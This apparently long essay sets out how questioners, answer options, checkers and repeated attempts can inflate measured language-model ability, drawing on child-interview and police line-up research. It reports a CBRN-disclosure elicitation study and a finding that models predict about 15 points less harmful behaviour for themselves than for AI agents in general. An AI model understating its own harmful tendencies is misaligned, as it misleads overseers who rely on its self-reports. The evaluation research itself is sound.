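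| Option-posing | "Was the clause about Poland?" | A new detail |
| Suggestive | "The clause was about Poland, wasn't it?" | A new detail and the expected reply |

The protocol discourages suggestive questions and leaves option-posing ones until last, because a detail from the interviewer can contaminate everything the child says afterwards. A questioner's details can affect a model's later answers in the same way, since the model's input includes the whole conversation so far.

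Lamb and colleagues report that even extensively trained interviewers seldom used open prompts, though many believed they were following the advice. With the script in front of them, interviewers used at least three times as many open prompts and about half as many option-posing and suggestive ones. Roughly a quarter of the details still came from those riskier prompts.

The people who designed the protocol also wrote this review. Interviewers in real cases rarely know what happened, so the field studies provide better evidence about how interviewers asked questions than about whether the children were right. The evidence on accuracy comes mostly from laboratory studies of known events, in which open questions repeatedly produced more accurate answers.

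### Repetition

A questioner who asks again implies that the first answer was wrong. If questioners do this only after wrong answers, the model can correctly infer from each repeated question that its answer was wrong.

A model that guesses at random on a multiple-choice question with four options has a 25% chance of being right. Suppose the questioner asks "Are you sure?" only when the answer is wrong, and the model then picks at random from the options it hasn't tried. Its chance of being right rises to 50% after the first round of this, 75% after the second and 100% after the third. The questioner never mentions an option, but he reveals the answer by when he stops asking, much as von Osten's head movements cued Hans to stop tapping.

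To avoid this, the questioner should object equally often to right and wrong answers. If he objects once to every answer, and the ignorant model always switches at random to one of the other three options, it loses the 25% it had right and gains a third of the 75% it had wrong, so it stays at 25%. A model that knows the answer and keeps it will do better.

### Praise

Garven and Wood (2000), in *The Effects of Reinforcement on Children's Mundane and Fantastic Claims*, separated reinforcement from the other McMartin techniques in interviews with 120 children aged 5 to 7. Children who received reinforcement made false allegations against a classroom visitor at a rate of 35%, compared with 12% for the controls. For questions about fantastic events, such as being taken from school in a helicopter, the rates were 52% and 5%.

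The helicopter questions are useful because nobody had to investigate whether the events had happened. A tester can mix similar questions about invented people or impossible events into an interview with a model. If a friendly, encouraging questioner gets the model to describe them too, its other answers need checking.

Interviewers can be warm, as long as their warmth doesn't depend on the answer. *International perspective on guidelines and policies for child custody*, a comparison of guidelines in several countries, lists this "non-contingent support" among the principles that child-interview protocols share. A questioner can apply the principle to a model by thanking it after every reply or after none.

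In a second interview, the children repeated their allegations even though the reinforcement had stopped. With a model, a tester can remove the effect by starting a new conversation. If the model no longer makes the claim, the praise or something else in the first conversation probably led the model to make it.

### Selective follow-up

Lamb and colleagues describe cued invitations as free of input from the interviewer because they use only details the child has already mentioned. This is true of the wording, but the questioner still chooses which detail to ask about, and one who knows the answer will tend to choose the useful one.

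Suppose a model offers four possible lines of reasoning, only one of which leads towards the answer, and the questioner picks one by saying "Tell me more about that." If this happens three times, someone choosing at random would pick the right line every time in only 1 of 64 conversations. A questioner who knows the answer could do so in all of them without stating any facts.

The model still contributed something, since it had to produce the right line each time. But it did not pick that line out from the wrong ones, which is the hard part of many problems. A tester who counts only the final answer credits the model with both producing the line and selecting it.

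### An informed expert and uninformed ones

This problem arose in a small study of what models might reveal about dangerous technology. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, used a biological risk that he and others were about to describe in a public report. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Before the report came out, he asked 12 people with graduate training in biology, none of whom knew about the report, to answer three questions on the subject within an hour. All 12 could search the web, and ten could also use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a new model.

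The people with the model averaged 28.5 out of 100 on a marking scheme based on the report, and the two without it averaged 43.5. An old magazine article on the subject scored 36 by itself, so the model did not seem to help. Esvelt then questioned the same model himself, trying not to reveal anything that would earn marks. After 15 minutes he submitted the model's summary of the conversation, which scored 80.2. When he tried the same with a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the score was 5.

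Esvelt attributes much of the difference to how people responded to the model's early mistakes. The participants mostly accepted them, while he asked the model for examples, extrapolations and second thoughts whether or not it had been right, which is a sensible precaution against objecting only when the model is wrong. But he also knew which subjects were worth discussing, and writes that his score "almost certainly benefited" from avoiding tangents that had probably distracted the others.

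Avoiding dead ends supplies the knowledge of where to look, but not the reasoning along the right path, which Sonnet may well have done itself. A participant with an hour had to work out where to look, and the model's confident mistakes made that harder.

Haiku's score is some evidence that the prompts did not simply contain the answers, since even a weak model can repeat what it reads. But Haiku is a poor naive control, because it kept insisting on a wrong conclusion, and a stronger model might have understood a hint that Haiku missed. The two conversations also differed, because Esvelt was responding to different replies. He says he cannot rule out having leaked critical information, or be confident that both models received equal help.

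The sample was also tiny, with only one informed questioner, and an average of two people is very unreliable. Sonnet also did the marking, so it may have favoured a summary in its own style. The study would have been more informative with a group of uninformed biologists told to keep asking for examples and second thoughts. Persistence would explain the result if they had scored close to 80, whereas Esvelt's knowledge probably made the difference if they had stayed near 28.

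The 28.5 is the better estimate of what this model would have revealed to an uninformed biologist, but the 80.2 is more useful as an early warning, because a later model might reach that score without the guidance. Both models date from 2024, so both scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

### Human guidance in AI mathematics

Nobody knows the answer to an open mathematical problem, so anyone who asks a model to solve one is, strictly speaking, a blind questioner. But an expert may know which approaches have failed and can often recognise a promising step, so they can give the model a good deal of guidance over a long conversation. A proof checker can establish that the resulting theorem is true, but not whether the idea came from the model or the expert.

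*From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) proposes a way for researchers to disclose this. Researchers record who formulated the problem, how the AI took part in the solution, who verified the result and who wrote the explanation. For the solution, they specify whether it involved a direct prompt, a sustained exchange between people and the model, or an automated process that ran the model repeatedly with other tools.

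Tian and Narayanan applied the scheme to recent results in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression, and often could not tell how the AI had taken part. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro found a counterexample to the Gaussian completely monotone conjecture, a claim about how entropy behaves as random noise is added, but it is unclear from the public account whether this took one prompt or a long interaction. They placed eight results in the group with limited disclosure. They also could not classify the interaction behind two manuscripts in OpenAI's public mathematics collection.

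Other papers give more detail. One credits GPT-5.6 Sol with discovering a proof "under interactive guidance". In another, Mahdavifar and Beirami say that AI systems produced the proof of the main theorem under the two authors' high-level direction and feedback, and that the authors themselves directed an extension and chose what to compute. Describing each part separately is more useful than making a single statement about the whole paper. Tian and Narayanan advise against dividing the credit by percentage, since the figure would depend on whether one counted time, text or originality.

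The category still reveals little about what the prompts contained, so readers need to see the prompts themselves. By their definition, even a direct prompt may include references or a partial derivation, which could contain the decisive step. An exchange of 50 messages might consist mostly of "please continue".

With the prompts and a saved copy of the model, they could also measure how much the guidance helped. They would give the model the problem alone 20 times, then the problem with the first human message 20 times, then with the first two messages, and so on. If the model solves the problem in none of the 20 attempts at first, in one after the second message and in 15 after the third, they would look closely at the third message. It may contain the key idea, or it may have prompted the model to use something it had already learned. They would need to edit the messages lightly, because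 some refer to the model's replies in the original conversation.

### When models describe themselves

Interviewers also ask models about themselves, such as whether they would lie under pressure or give in to a user who objects. The replies are fluent, but a model's training text includes a lot about AI systems, and the model could be describing those. If a description fits every other model equally well, it is no evidence that the model knows anything specific about itself.

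Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, turned this into a test. They measured how models behaved in nine evaluations, then asked each model to predict its own rates. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure in each school or university subject. They scored the predictions by correlation, where 1 means predictions and behaviour rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

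Across 12 models and model settings, the correlation between what models said about themselves and how they behaved was 0.04 when they had only a description of the situation. It rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. Even the higher figure is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because general answers predicted behaviour slightly better. When Blandfort and Pawar showed the same models the same test questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation with each model's behaviour was 0.28. For the average of what the other models said about themselves, it was 0.35.

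Averaging partly cancels out individual errors, so the last figure slightly favours the average over the single model. A more direct comparison is between how well a model's answers fit its own behaviour and how well they fit that of other models, and the difference was only 0.02. Larger, more recent models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but not at identifying which tendencies were their own.

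This was not because the models all behaved alike. On some tests, nearly all of the measurable variation was specific to the model, so there was plenty about itself that a model could have known. On others, such as which school subjects are hard, the models were so similar that the tests could hardly have detected self-knowledge. Asking about "you" did have one clear effect. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

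These results concern measurable behaviour. If a model says that it feels curious or afraid, there is no agreed measurement to check the statement against. An interviewer can still ask several models the same questions and compare their accounts. If the accounts match, they may be true of all the models, or the models may have learned them from similar text.

### Four controls on the questioner

A blind questioner should understand the subject but not know the answer. Someone who understands too little will miss an ability the model has, as Esvelt's participants may have done, so an informed questioner is worth using as well. The difference between the model's scores with the two questioners shows how much the informed one contributed, if both are equally skilled and persistent. Anyone who edits the prompts or marks the replies should be blind too.

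With a fixed script, the tester decides in advance how many questions to ask, when to ask the model to reconsider and which remarks to follow up. For example, the tester might ask about everything the model mentions, in order. A script that stays the same for 100 different questions can hardly contain the answers to all of them. It will also be clumsier than a good interviewer, and a model may fail because it was never asked about the one thing it needed to explain.

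A full transcript lets other people check what the questioner did. It should include the conversations that went nowhere, since reporting only the best of ten is another way of selecting answers. The hint-leak test can be extended to a whole conversation by showing a new reader only the questioner's messages and asking for the answer. If the reader does better than someone who has seen only the original question, the questioner revealed information about the answer.

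Finally, the tester can give a second questioner a false answer and let them believe it. Wheeler and colleagues did this in effect when they showed the helper a different picture. Using a language model as the questioner avoids deceiving a person, but that model must not already know the right answer. Suppose the target gives the right answer in 80% of conversations with correctly informed questioners, and the false answer in 55% of conversations with misinformed ones. The target then knew roughly 25% of the items, by the calculation used earlier for planted answers.

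The false answer has to be plausible, or the questioner will realize it is false and stop pushing for it. As before, the estimate will be too low if the target abandons answers it knows. But when the target gives the right answer to someone who sincerely expects a different one, it is hard to argue that the questioner supplied it.

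## Answer options: recognising compared with recalling

A multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options, so even a blind questioner with a fixed script supplies it. The model only has to tell that answer apart from the wrong options, called distractors. Many of the best-known tests of language models use this format because a computer can mark the answers instantly.

### Recall and recognition

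In free recall, people report whatever they remember of a list, in any order. In cued recall, they get a hint for each item, such as the category names in Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment. In a recognition test, they see the item itself and either say whether it was on the list or pick it out from others.

Recognising an answer is usually easier than recalling it. The traditional explanation is that recall takes two steps, bringing a candidate to mind and then deciding whether it is right, while recognition takes only the second. Someone who can't think of the capital of Australia may still choose correctly from Canberra, Perth, Hobart and Darwin. Someone who never knew it may also choose correctly, by guessing or by ruling out the others.

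People can also fail to recognise words that they can recall. Tulving and Thomson showed this in 1973, in an experiment that *Encoding specificity revisited* (2012) describes. People studied pairs of words such as "whisky" and "WATER". They had to learn the word in capitals, and knew that the other one might help them later. Next they saw a new word, such as "lake", and wrote down six words it brought to mind, which often included "water". They circled the ones they believed they had studied, but these included only 24% of the studied words they had written down. When they saw the original cues again, such as "whisky", they recalled 63% of the studied words.

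This is probably because they had learned "water" as something to drink, and "lake" made them think of something to swim in. Recognition failed much more often for some words than for others. Between 13 and 21 people wrote down each of "cold", "light" and "water", and none of them recognised the word they had written, while more than half of those who wrote down "queen" recognised it.

This doesn't make recall the easier test in general, because the people in the experiment had a good cue for recall and a misleading context for recognition. *When is recall higher than recognition?*, which reports an earlier experiment with a similar result, accepts that recall would have fallen below recognition without the cues.

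The effect also occurs with general knowledge, which is closer to what testers ask of a model. Muter (1978), in *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory*, asked 54 people which surnames on a list belonged to someone famous, and later gave them cues to the same names. They had failed to recognise 53.4% of the names they then recalled. For example, a person might pass over "Cooper" in the list but write it after reading "Author of *The Last of the Mohicans*: James Fenimore".

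In *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning* (Muter, 1984), 24 students did the same with common and unusual surnames. They had failed to recognise about 35% of the common names they later recalled, but only 1.4% of the unusual ones, such as Kierkegaard. Muter's explanation is that "Cooper" can bring to mind some Cooper who isn't famous, whereas few people have heard of more than one Kierkegaard.

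In most multiple-choice tests, the question works as a cue, so failures of this kind should be rarer. But a model that picks the wrong option may still be able to answer correctly without seeing any options.

### Being able to tell and being willing to say yes

A score on a yes-or-no recognition test depends partly on how willing people are to say yes. Signal detection theory separates this willingness from sensitivity, the ability to tell right items from wrong ones. It uses the hit rate, which is how often people say yes to a right item, and the false-alarm rate, which is how often they say yes to a wrong one.

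Muter's students picked out 46% of the famous common names and 47% of the famous unusual ones, so they seem to have been equally good at both. But they also picked 14.9% of the common names that weren't famous, and only 5.4% of the unusual ones. The standard measure of sensitivity, called d′ ("d-prime"), takes both figures into account:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the common names,

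d′ = −0.11 − (−1.04) = 0.93

and for the unusual names,

d′ = −0.07 − (−1.61) = 1.54

The students were a good deal better at telling which unusual names were famous. Their hit rate didn't show it because they were also more reluctant to circle an unusual name. (These are rough values, since they pool all the students and all the names.)

If a model says yes to 90% of true statements, that is therefore little evidence of knowledge until the tester has also tried it on false ones. Praise and leading questions can raise the rate of yes answers to both. Garven and Wood measured false alarms of this kind with their helicopter questions.

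Multiple choice avoids most of this problem by making the model choose, but it creates another because the options may differ in ways unrelated to the question.

### Picking the suspect without having seen the crime

Psychologists found that problem in police line-ups. Colloff, Wade and Strange compare a witness who picks the person most like the culprit to a student who picks the option most like a right answer. If the culprit had a beard and the suspect is the only man in the line-up with one, a witness who doesn't remember the culprit's face can still pick out the suspect.

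In 1973 Doob and Kirshenbaum introduced a test for this. The tester shows the line-up and the real witness's description to mock witnesses, who never saw the crime and so serve as naive controls, and asks them to pick out the suspect. In a fair line-up of six, about one in six should choose him. If many more do, something in the line-up or the description points to him, and a real witness's choice of the same man is weaker evidence.

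A small group of mock witnesses gives only a rough answer. Tredoux (1999), in *Statistical Considerations when Determining Measures of Lineup Size and Lineup Bias*, imagines that 8 out of 21 pick the suspect from a line-up of six. That is 38%, more than twice the chance rate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 59%. Tredoux recommends calculating the exact probability as well. If everyone chose at random, 8 or more of the 21 would pick the suspect only about 1.6% of the time. So the line-up is probably biased, but the bias could be slight or very large.

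Functional size is another way to express the result. It is the number of mock witnesses divided by the number who pick the suspect, here 21/8, or about 2.6. Mock witnesses are therefore about as likely to pick the suspect as they would be in a fair line-up of two or three people.

Real line-ups often fail the test. In *Assessment of Bias in Police Lineups*, Steblay and Wells (2020) compiled mock-witness results for 365 line-ups from eight American cities. In 149 (41%), mock witnesses picked the suspect significantly more often than chance. The police knew that researchers were collecting data, and Steblay and Wells conclude that fair line-ups are hard to build.

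Averages can hide this bias. In their own sample of 190 line-ups, mock witnesses picked the suspect 21% of the time, not significantly more than the 17% expected by chance. But a third of the line-ups were biased towards the suspect, and in about a quarter the suspect was picked less often than expected. The two kinds partly cancelled out in the average, but suspects in the first kind were still picked too often.

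The suspect can also get roughly his fair share of picks when several of the fillers are poor alternatives to him. In an example from the University of Texas at El Paso, 20 out of 101 mock witnesses picked the suspect. Two fillers drew 34 and 33 picks, but the other three drew only 14 in total.

Steblay and Wells also had the real witnesses' decisions for those 190 line-ups. A disproportionate share of the identifications of the suspect came from biased line-ups when witnesses saw all the photographs together, but not when they saw them one at a time. Real witnesses therefore do not always use a clue that mock witnesses can use.

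### Answering without the question

In the choices-only test, the tester gives a model the options from a multiple-choice exam without the questions. Any score above chance must come from the options or from what the model has already learned about the exam.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3 4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. Where a test had no separate training questions, they trained the model on half of the test and scored it on the other half. They used MMLU, the test of school and university subjects, MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options, and a revised version of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. They also used SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions, and MMMU-Pro, which has questions about images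 that the model also didn't see.

| Test | Chance | Score from the options alone | Functional size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 2.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 2.4 |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 2.9 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 2.0 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 1.2 |

The last column gives the line-up measure, which is 1 divided by the score. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question and MMLU has four, but MMLU-Pro is slightly easier to guess for a reader trained on its options. A language model wrote the extra distractors for MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that this made the right answers easier to spot.

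Revised tests can fail in the same way. The original TruthfulQA offered several wrong options, and other researchers found that picking the odd one out often gave the right answer. The revised version has only one wrong option, which rules this out, but Qwen still scored 83%. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag, and its makers had checked that a model did worse on it without the question. After fine-tuning, Qwen scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

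Memorising the test answers in training can't easily explain how models got all of these results without seeing the question, since Chandak and colleagues also got above-chance scores by fine-tuning much smaller models of an older type.

These scores show how much the options reveal to a model fine-tuned on them, and a model taking the test normally has had no such training. Qwen scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone without fine-tuning, compared with 41% with it. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model may not use a shortcut when it can see the question.

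Any estimate of what a model knows depends heavily on the choice of control. If a model scores 70% on MMLU-Pro, the guessing correction implies that it knows 67% of the answers when the control is pure chance, 61% when it is Qwen before fine-tuning, and 49% when it is Qwen after fine-tuning. The lowest figure is probably too low, because it assumes that the model exploits the options as well as the fine-tuned Qwen does.

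### Comparing multiple choice with open answers

Chandak and colleagues also asked whether multiple choice identifies the questions that a model can answer unaided. They tested Qwen2.5 7B on MATH, a collection of competition problems. They chose MATH because it also exists in a multiple-choice version and because a program can reliably check the open answers.

They measured agreement with a statistic called Scott's pi, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce:

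π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of questions on which two tests agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems in both forms. It gets 45 right both ways and 20 wrong both ways. It gets another 30 right only with the options, and 5 right only without them. The tests agree on 65 of the 100 problems, which sounds respectable. But the model scores 75% on one test and 50% on the other, an average of 62.5%, and two unrelated tests with that average would agree on 0.625² + 0.375² = 53% of the problems. So

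π = (0.65 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.25

The figure for multiple choice on MATH was very low, at 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the right option but gave a wrong open answer.

Some of those must have been lucky guesses, but the options can help in other ways. If the problem is to find a whole number n for which n³ + n = 130, a model can try each option until one works. The options can also reveal a mistake. Chandak and colleagues noticed that models usually solve the problem first and then look at the options. If their answer isn't there, they start again or go through the options one by one. The questioner in the last section gave the same kind of help by objecting only to wrong answers.

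In the other 15% of disagreements, the model solved the problem unaided and then picked the wrong option. Some of these cases probably reflect ordinary variation between two attempts. Still, for models, as for Tulving and Thomson's participants, each test misses some things that the other detects.

Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching instead. The model answers the open question, and a second model, given the right answer, decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. The matcher doesn't have to be able to solve the problem, and even a very small one, Qwen3 1.7B, reached an agreement of 0.97 with the checking program. DeepSeek V3, which is about 400 times as large, reached 0.98 as a matcher but only 0.72 when it had to judge answers without knowing the right one.

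They also showed the model one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. A question counted as right only if the model accepted the right option and rejected all the others. This gave a total score of about 50%, very close to the 52% from answer matching, but π was only 0.43 because the two methods often differed on which questions the model could answer. That difference is harmless when ranking models by total score, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether a model knows a particular fact.

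No program can check answers in ordinary language, so two of the researchers marked hundreds of answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The marks from small matchers agreed with the researchers' marks almost as well as the two researchers' marks agreed with each other. Nobody in the study tried to fool the matcher, for example by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. A tester can reduce the risk of such tricks by asking for a single final answer and marking only that.

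All these figures use the open answer as the ground truth. This makes sense for judging how useful a model is, because users rarely supply a list of options. It makes less sense for judging what a model knows. A model that answers correctly only when given the options may have guessed or used a shortcut, but it may also have recognised an answer that it couldn't produce.

### Working out the hidden question

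A high choices-only score is just as ambiguous. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might use a trick and choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer from the options that the question is probably about recycling, and supply the answer from its own knowledge that people recycle cans.

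BenchMarker, a tool for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, tries to tell these cases apart. Three strong models see only the options. They pick an answer and then guess what the question was, and another model compares the guess with the real question. BenchMarker reports a shortcut only if the models pick the right answer and guess the wrong question. On TruthfulQA the models could answer 83% of the questions from the options, but only 6% counted as shortcuts. (It is a coincidence that Chandak and colleagues' fine-tuned model also scored 83%.)

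This correction is useful but may be too lenient. A model that has memorised a test can reconstruct the question perfectly, and BenchMarker's shortcut check would then treat its success as harmless. This is a real risk for TruthfulQA, because BenchMarker's separate search for leaked questions found 47% of the benchmark's questions online. The shortcut check also makes mistakes. The model that compares the reconstructed questions with the originals agreed with human judges in 82% of cases, while always answering "no shortcut" would have agreed in 64%.

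Balepur and colleagues then gave ten models the complete questions from 12 tests. Averaged over the tests, the models got 73% right on the questions with shortcuts and 77% on the rest. If the models had relied heavily on the shortcuts, they should have scored higher on the questions that had them, unless those questions were much harder in other ways. This fits the caution that models may not use a shortcut that is available.

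The tool also flagged problems with MMLU-Pro's extra distractors. It flagged implausible distractors in 17% of the questions, compared with 7% in MMLU, and more than one correct option in 22%, compared with 10%. One question asks how much an atomic number changes. The right answer is "zero", but one of the distractors is "does not change", so a model that picks it is marked wrong despite knowing the answer.

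### What open questions miss

Open questions can miss knowledge that a model has. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives Sydney a probability of 60% and Canberra 30%. It will usually say Sydney, and the tester will conclude that it doesn't know. If the options are Canberra, Perth, Hobart and Darwin, it will probably choose Canberra. The model had some information favouring Canberra, which the open question missed. But the multiple-choice test also helped by leaving out Sydney, the wrong answer the model preferred. With Sydney among the options, the model would probably have been wrong again, so whether partial knowledge like this earns a mark depends on which wrong answers are offered.

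Some multiple-choice questions also can't be used without their options. "Which of the following is correct?" is an extreme case, but many others don't make clear how specific the answer should be, or have several good answers. When Chandak and colleagues kept only the questions that were specific enough and had a single answer, they discarded more than half, including most of those in law, history and psychology. A matcher would have marked as wrong many good answers to the discarded questions.

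On the GPQA-Diamond questions left after this selection, scores fell by more than 20 percentage points when the options were removed, and the best model tested got 60%. The models were from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would do better. Part of the drop may come from answers that the models could recognise but not produce. The rest could come from lucky guesses, elimination and checking against the options, and the total drop isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

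### Controls for answer options

A tester can begin to separate them by asking the open question first and giving the options afterwards, in a new conversation. Each question then has one of four results:

| Open question | With options | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model knows the answer and can produce it |
| Wrong | Right | Recognition, partial knowledge, a shortcut or a guess |
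| Right | Wrong | The options misled the model, or the open answer was lucky |
| Wrong | Wrong | Neither test found any knowledge |

The second row needs a control. Suppose a model misses 80 open questions and then gets 44 of them right with four options. Blind guessing would get 20 right, so after correcting for guessing, the share it recognised is (44 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 40%, or 32 questions. But if a choices-only reader gets 28 of the same 80 right, the share drops to (44 − 28) / (80 − 28) = 31%, or about 25 questions. The reader should answer these same 80 questions, because a score for the whole test could hide a difference between these questions and the rest, as the average did for the line-ups.

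Writing options that don't hint at the answer is better still. Distractors should match the right answer in length, grammar and level of detail, and should be mistakes that people or models really make. Asking a model to fix existing questions is unreliable. When Balepur and colleagues asked three models to fix faulty questions from TruthfulQA, at most about a third came out without flaws, and more than half had new flaws.

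One solution is to use the same options for several questions. Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth can serve for all of these:

- What is the capital of Australia?
- What is Australia's largest city?
- Which Australian city hosted the 1956 Olympics?
- What is the capital of Western Australia?

Each city is right once, so a reader who sees only the options will average 25% however clever it is. Sydney can still tempt a model that half knows the capital. The model has to get each question in a separate conversation, or it could use its earlier answers to eliminate options. (The concealed information test, which looks for bodily reactions to a true detail among false ones, also depends on options that look equally plausible to an innocent person.)

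Finally, some sets of options should not contain the right answer. This happens in police line-ups, intentionally or not, whenever the suspect is innocent. In-Mind's *Would you recognize the perpetrator?* uses signal detection theory to divide the outcomes into four, depending on whether the suspect is the culprit and whether the witness picks someone. A witness who always picks someone will look good whenever the suspect is guilty, so only a line-up without the culprit can reveal the habit.

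Every question put to a model should include the option "none of these", because the phrase would be a clue if it appeared only when it was true. Suppose two models each answer 400 questions that have this option and four others, one of which is right, and both models get 250 right. They then answer 400 similar questions in which another distractor replaces the right option. The first model picks a distractor 40 times, and the second picks one 200 times.

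If models pick a distractor only when they don't know the answer, and pick at random, then the number of lucky guesses each made when the right option was there is about a quarter of the number of distractors it picked. That gives 10 lucky guesses for the first model and 50 for the second, so the first knew about 240 answers and the second about 200, although an ordinary multiple-choice test would have given them the same score.

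The calculation fails if a model knows the answer but rejects the right option, perhaps because the wording differs slightly from the model's own answer. The open questions will show whether this is happening, because the model will answer them correctly but choose "none of these" when it is given the options.

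## Repeated attempts, answer checkers and outside tools

If a model guesses eight times at each question on a four-option test, and the tester counts a question as solved when any guess is right, the model will solve about 90% of the questions without knowing any of the answers. With one guess per question, it would solve about 25%. The tester supplies the difference by picking the right guess out of the eight.

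### What a checker can add

In best-of-N selection, a model attempts a question N times and a checker keeps the best attempt. If the checker has the answer key, its choice carries information about the answer. One bit is the information in a reply to a yes-or-no question when both replies are equally likely. Choosing one of N attempts conveys at most log₂ N bits, so a checker can add up to 3 bits with 8 attempts and up to 10 bits with 1,024.

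Suppose the answer is one of 1,000 equally plausible numbers, so identifying it takes about 10 bits of information. A model that guesses at random is right 0.1% of the time, and 64 attempts raise that to at most 6.4%. A checker that picks out the correct attempt supplies up to 6 of the 10 bits, and the rest come from chance.

This is the most that selection can add for any one answer, and the average over all the answers the checker might pick is lower. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this average is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N in natural-log units. For 8 attempts, the limit is 1.20, or about 1.7 bits.

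Some checkers work without an answer key. A program can run a model's code against a set of tests, and a proof checker can verify a proof nobody has seen before. Users can run these checkers too, so best-of-N fairly measures what the model and the checker can do together. It still overstates what the model knows, since the model may not have known which of its attempts was right. When the checker needs an answer key, the combined score isn't useful either, because anyone who has the key doesn't need the model.

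### Pass@k and the guessing floor

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so testers usually make a larger number, n, and count the right ones, c. They then calculate how often k attempts drawn at random from the n would include a right one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, write the usual estimator as

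pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If 2 of 10 attempts are right, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 56 of them contain only wrong ones. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The score on a whole test is the average over its problems.

If each guess has a chance g of being right and the guesses are independent, a model that knows nothing will score

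1 − (1 − g)^k

With g = 0.25 and k = 8, this guessing floor is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. A model that knows half the answers would score 62.5% with one attempt and 95% with eight. The guessing correction gives the right share in both cases, but only if the tester corrects the eight-attempt score with the eight-attempt floor.

Open questions have a lower floor, but it still rises with k. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone picking numbers at random would solve 12% of the problems within 128 attempts at each, and 64% within 1,024. A model's guesses aren't spread evenly, so its floor may be higher or lower.

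### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This is also selection, but it changes the model's weights. Researchers disagree about whether it adds ability or only makes the model more likely to give answers it could already produce before this training, when it was the base model.

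Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing base and trained models at large k on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points at k = 128. Base models could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that their trained versions could. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models better at reaching solutions they already had, without adding new ones.

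Their method can detect added ability, because a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions beat its base model across the whole curve. To check for lucky guesses, they also read the reasoning behind the base model's right answers to the hardest problems it solved. The model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 school word problems. The same was true of 5 of 6 AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case, but six problems are very few. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

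Wen and colleagues replied that guessing matters more than this suggests. They counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was correct too, and compared one base model with its trained version on five mathematics tests. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under the stricter count, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was small on two easier tests, and training did not improve results on Minerva.

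Checking the reasoning makes sense when answering with random numbers could score 64%. But the judge was another language model, and a solution passed only if its reasoning was complete as well as accurate, so a base model could fail by skipping a few steps in sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues judged each solution several times and checked some of the difficult ones by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

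*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains the crossing curves by polarisation, in which training pushes some problems towards certain success and others towards failure. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 5%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 17.5% to 45%, while average pass@64 falls from 98% to 50%. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), training helps when the model's most common answer is right and hurts when the right answer appears but less often than a wrong one. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) concludes that a crossover shows how training moved probability between problems, not an absolute limit on what the base model could do.

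A total score can also hide gains on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. After training, the model could solve some of them, but it stopped solving a larger number of other problems. As a control, the base model should get another 256 attempts at the problems it failed, since it would probably solve some of them too. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average still has a 77% chance of failing it 256 times in a row. A second result avoids this difficulty because it covers two whole benchmarks. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on both.

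Some of the recent evidence deserves little weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its answer "decisive" because pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 after training, but failing one more problem in a set of 30 would account for that drop.

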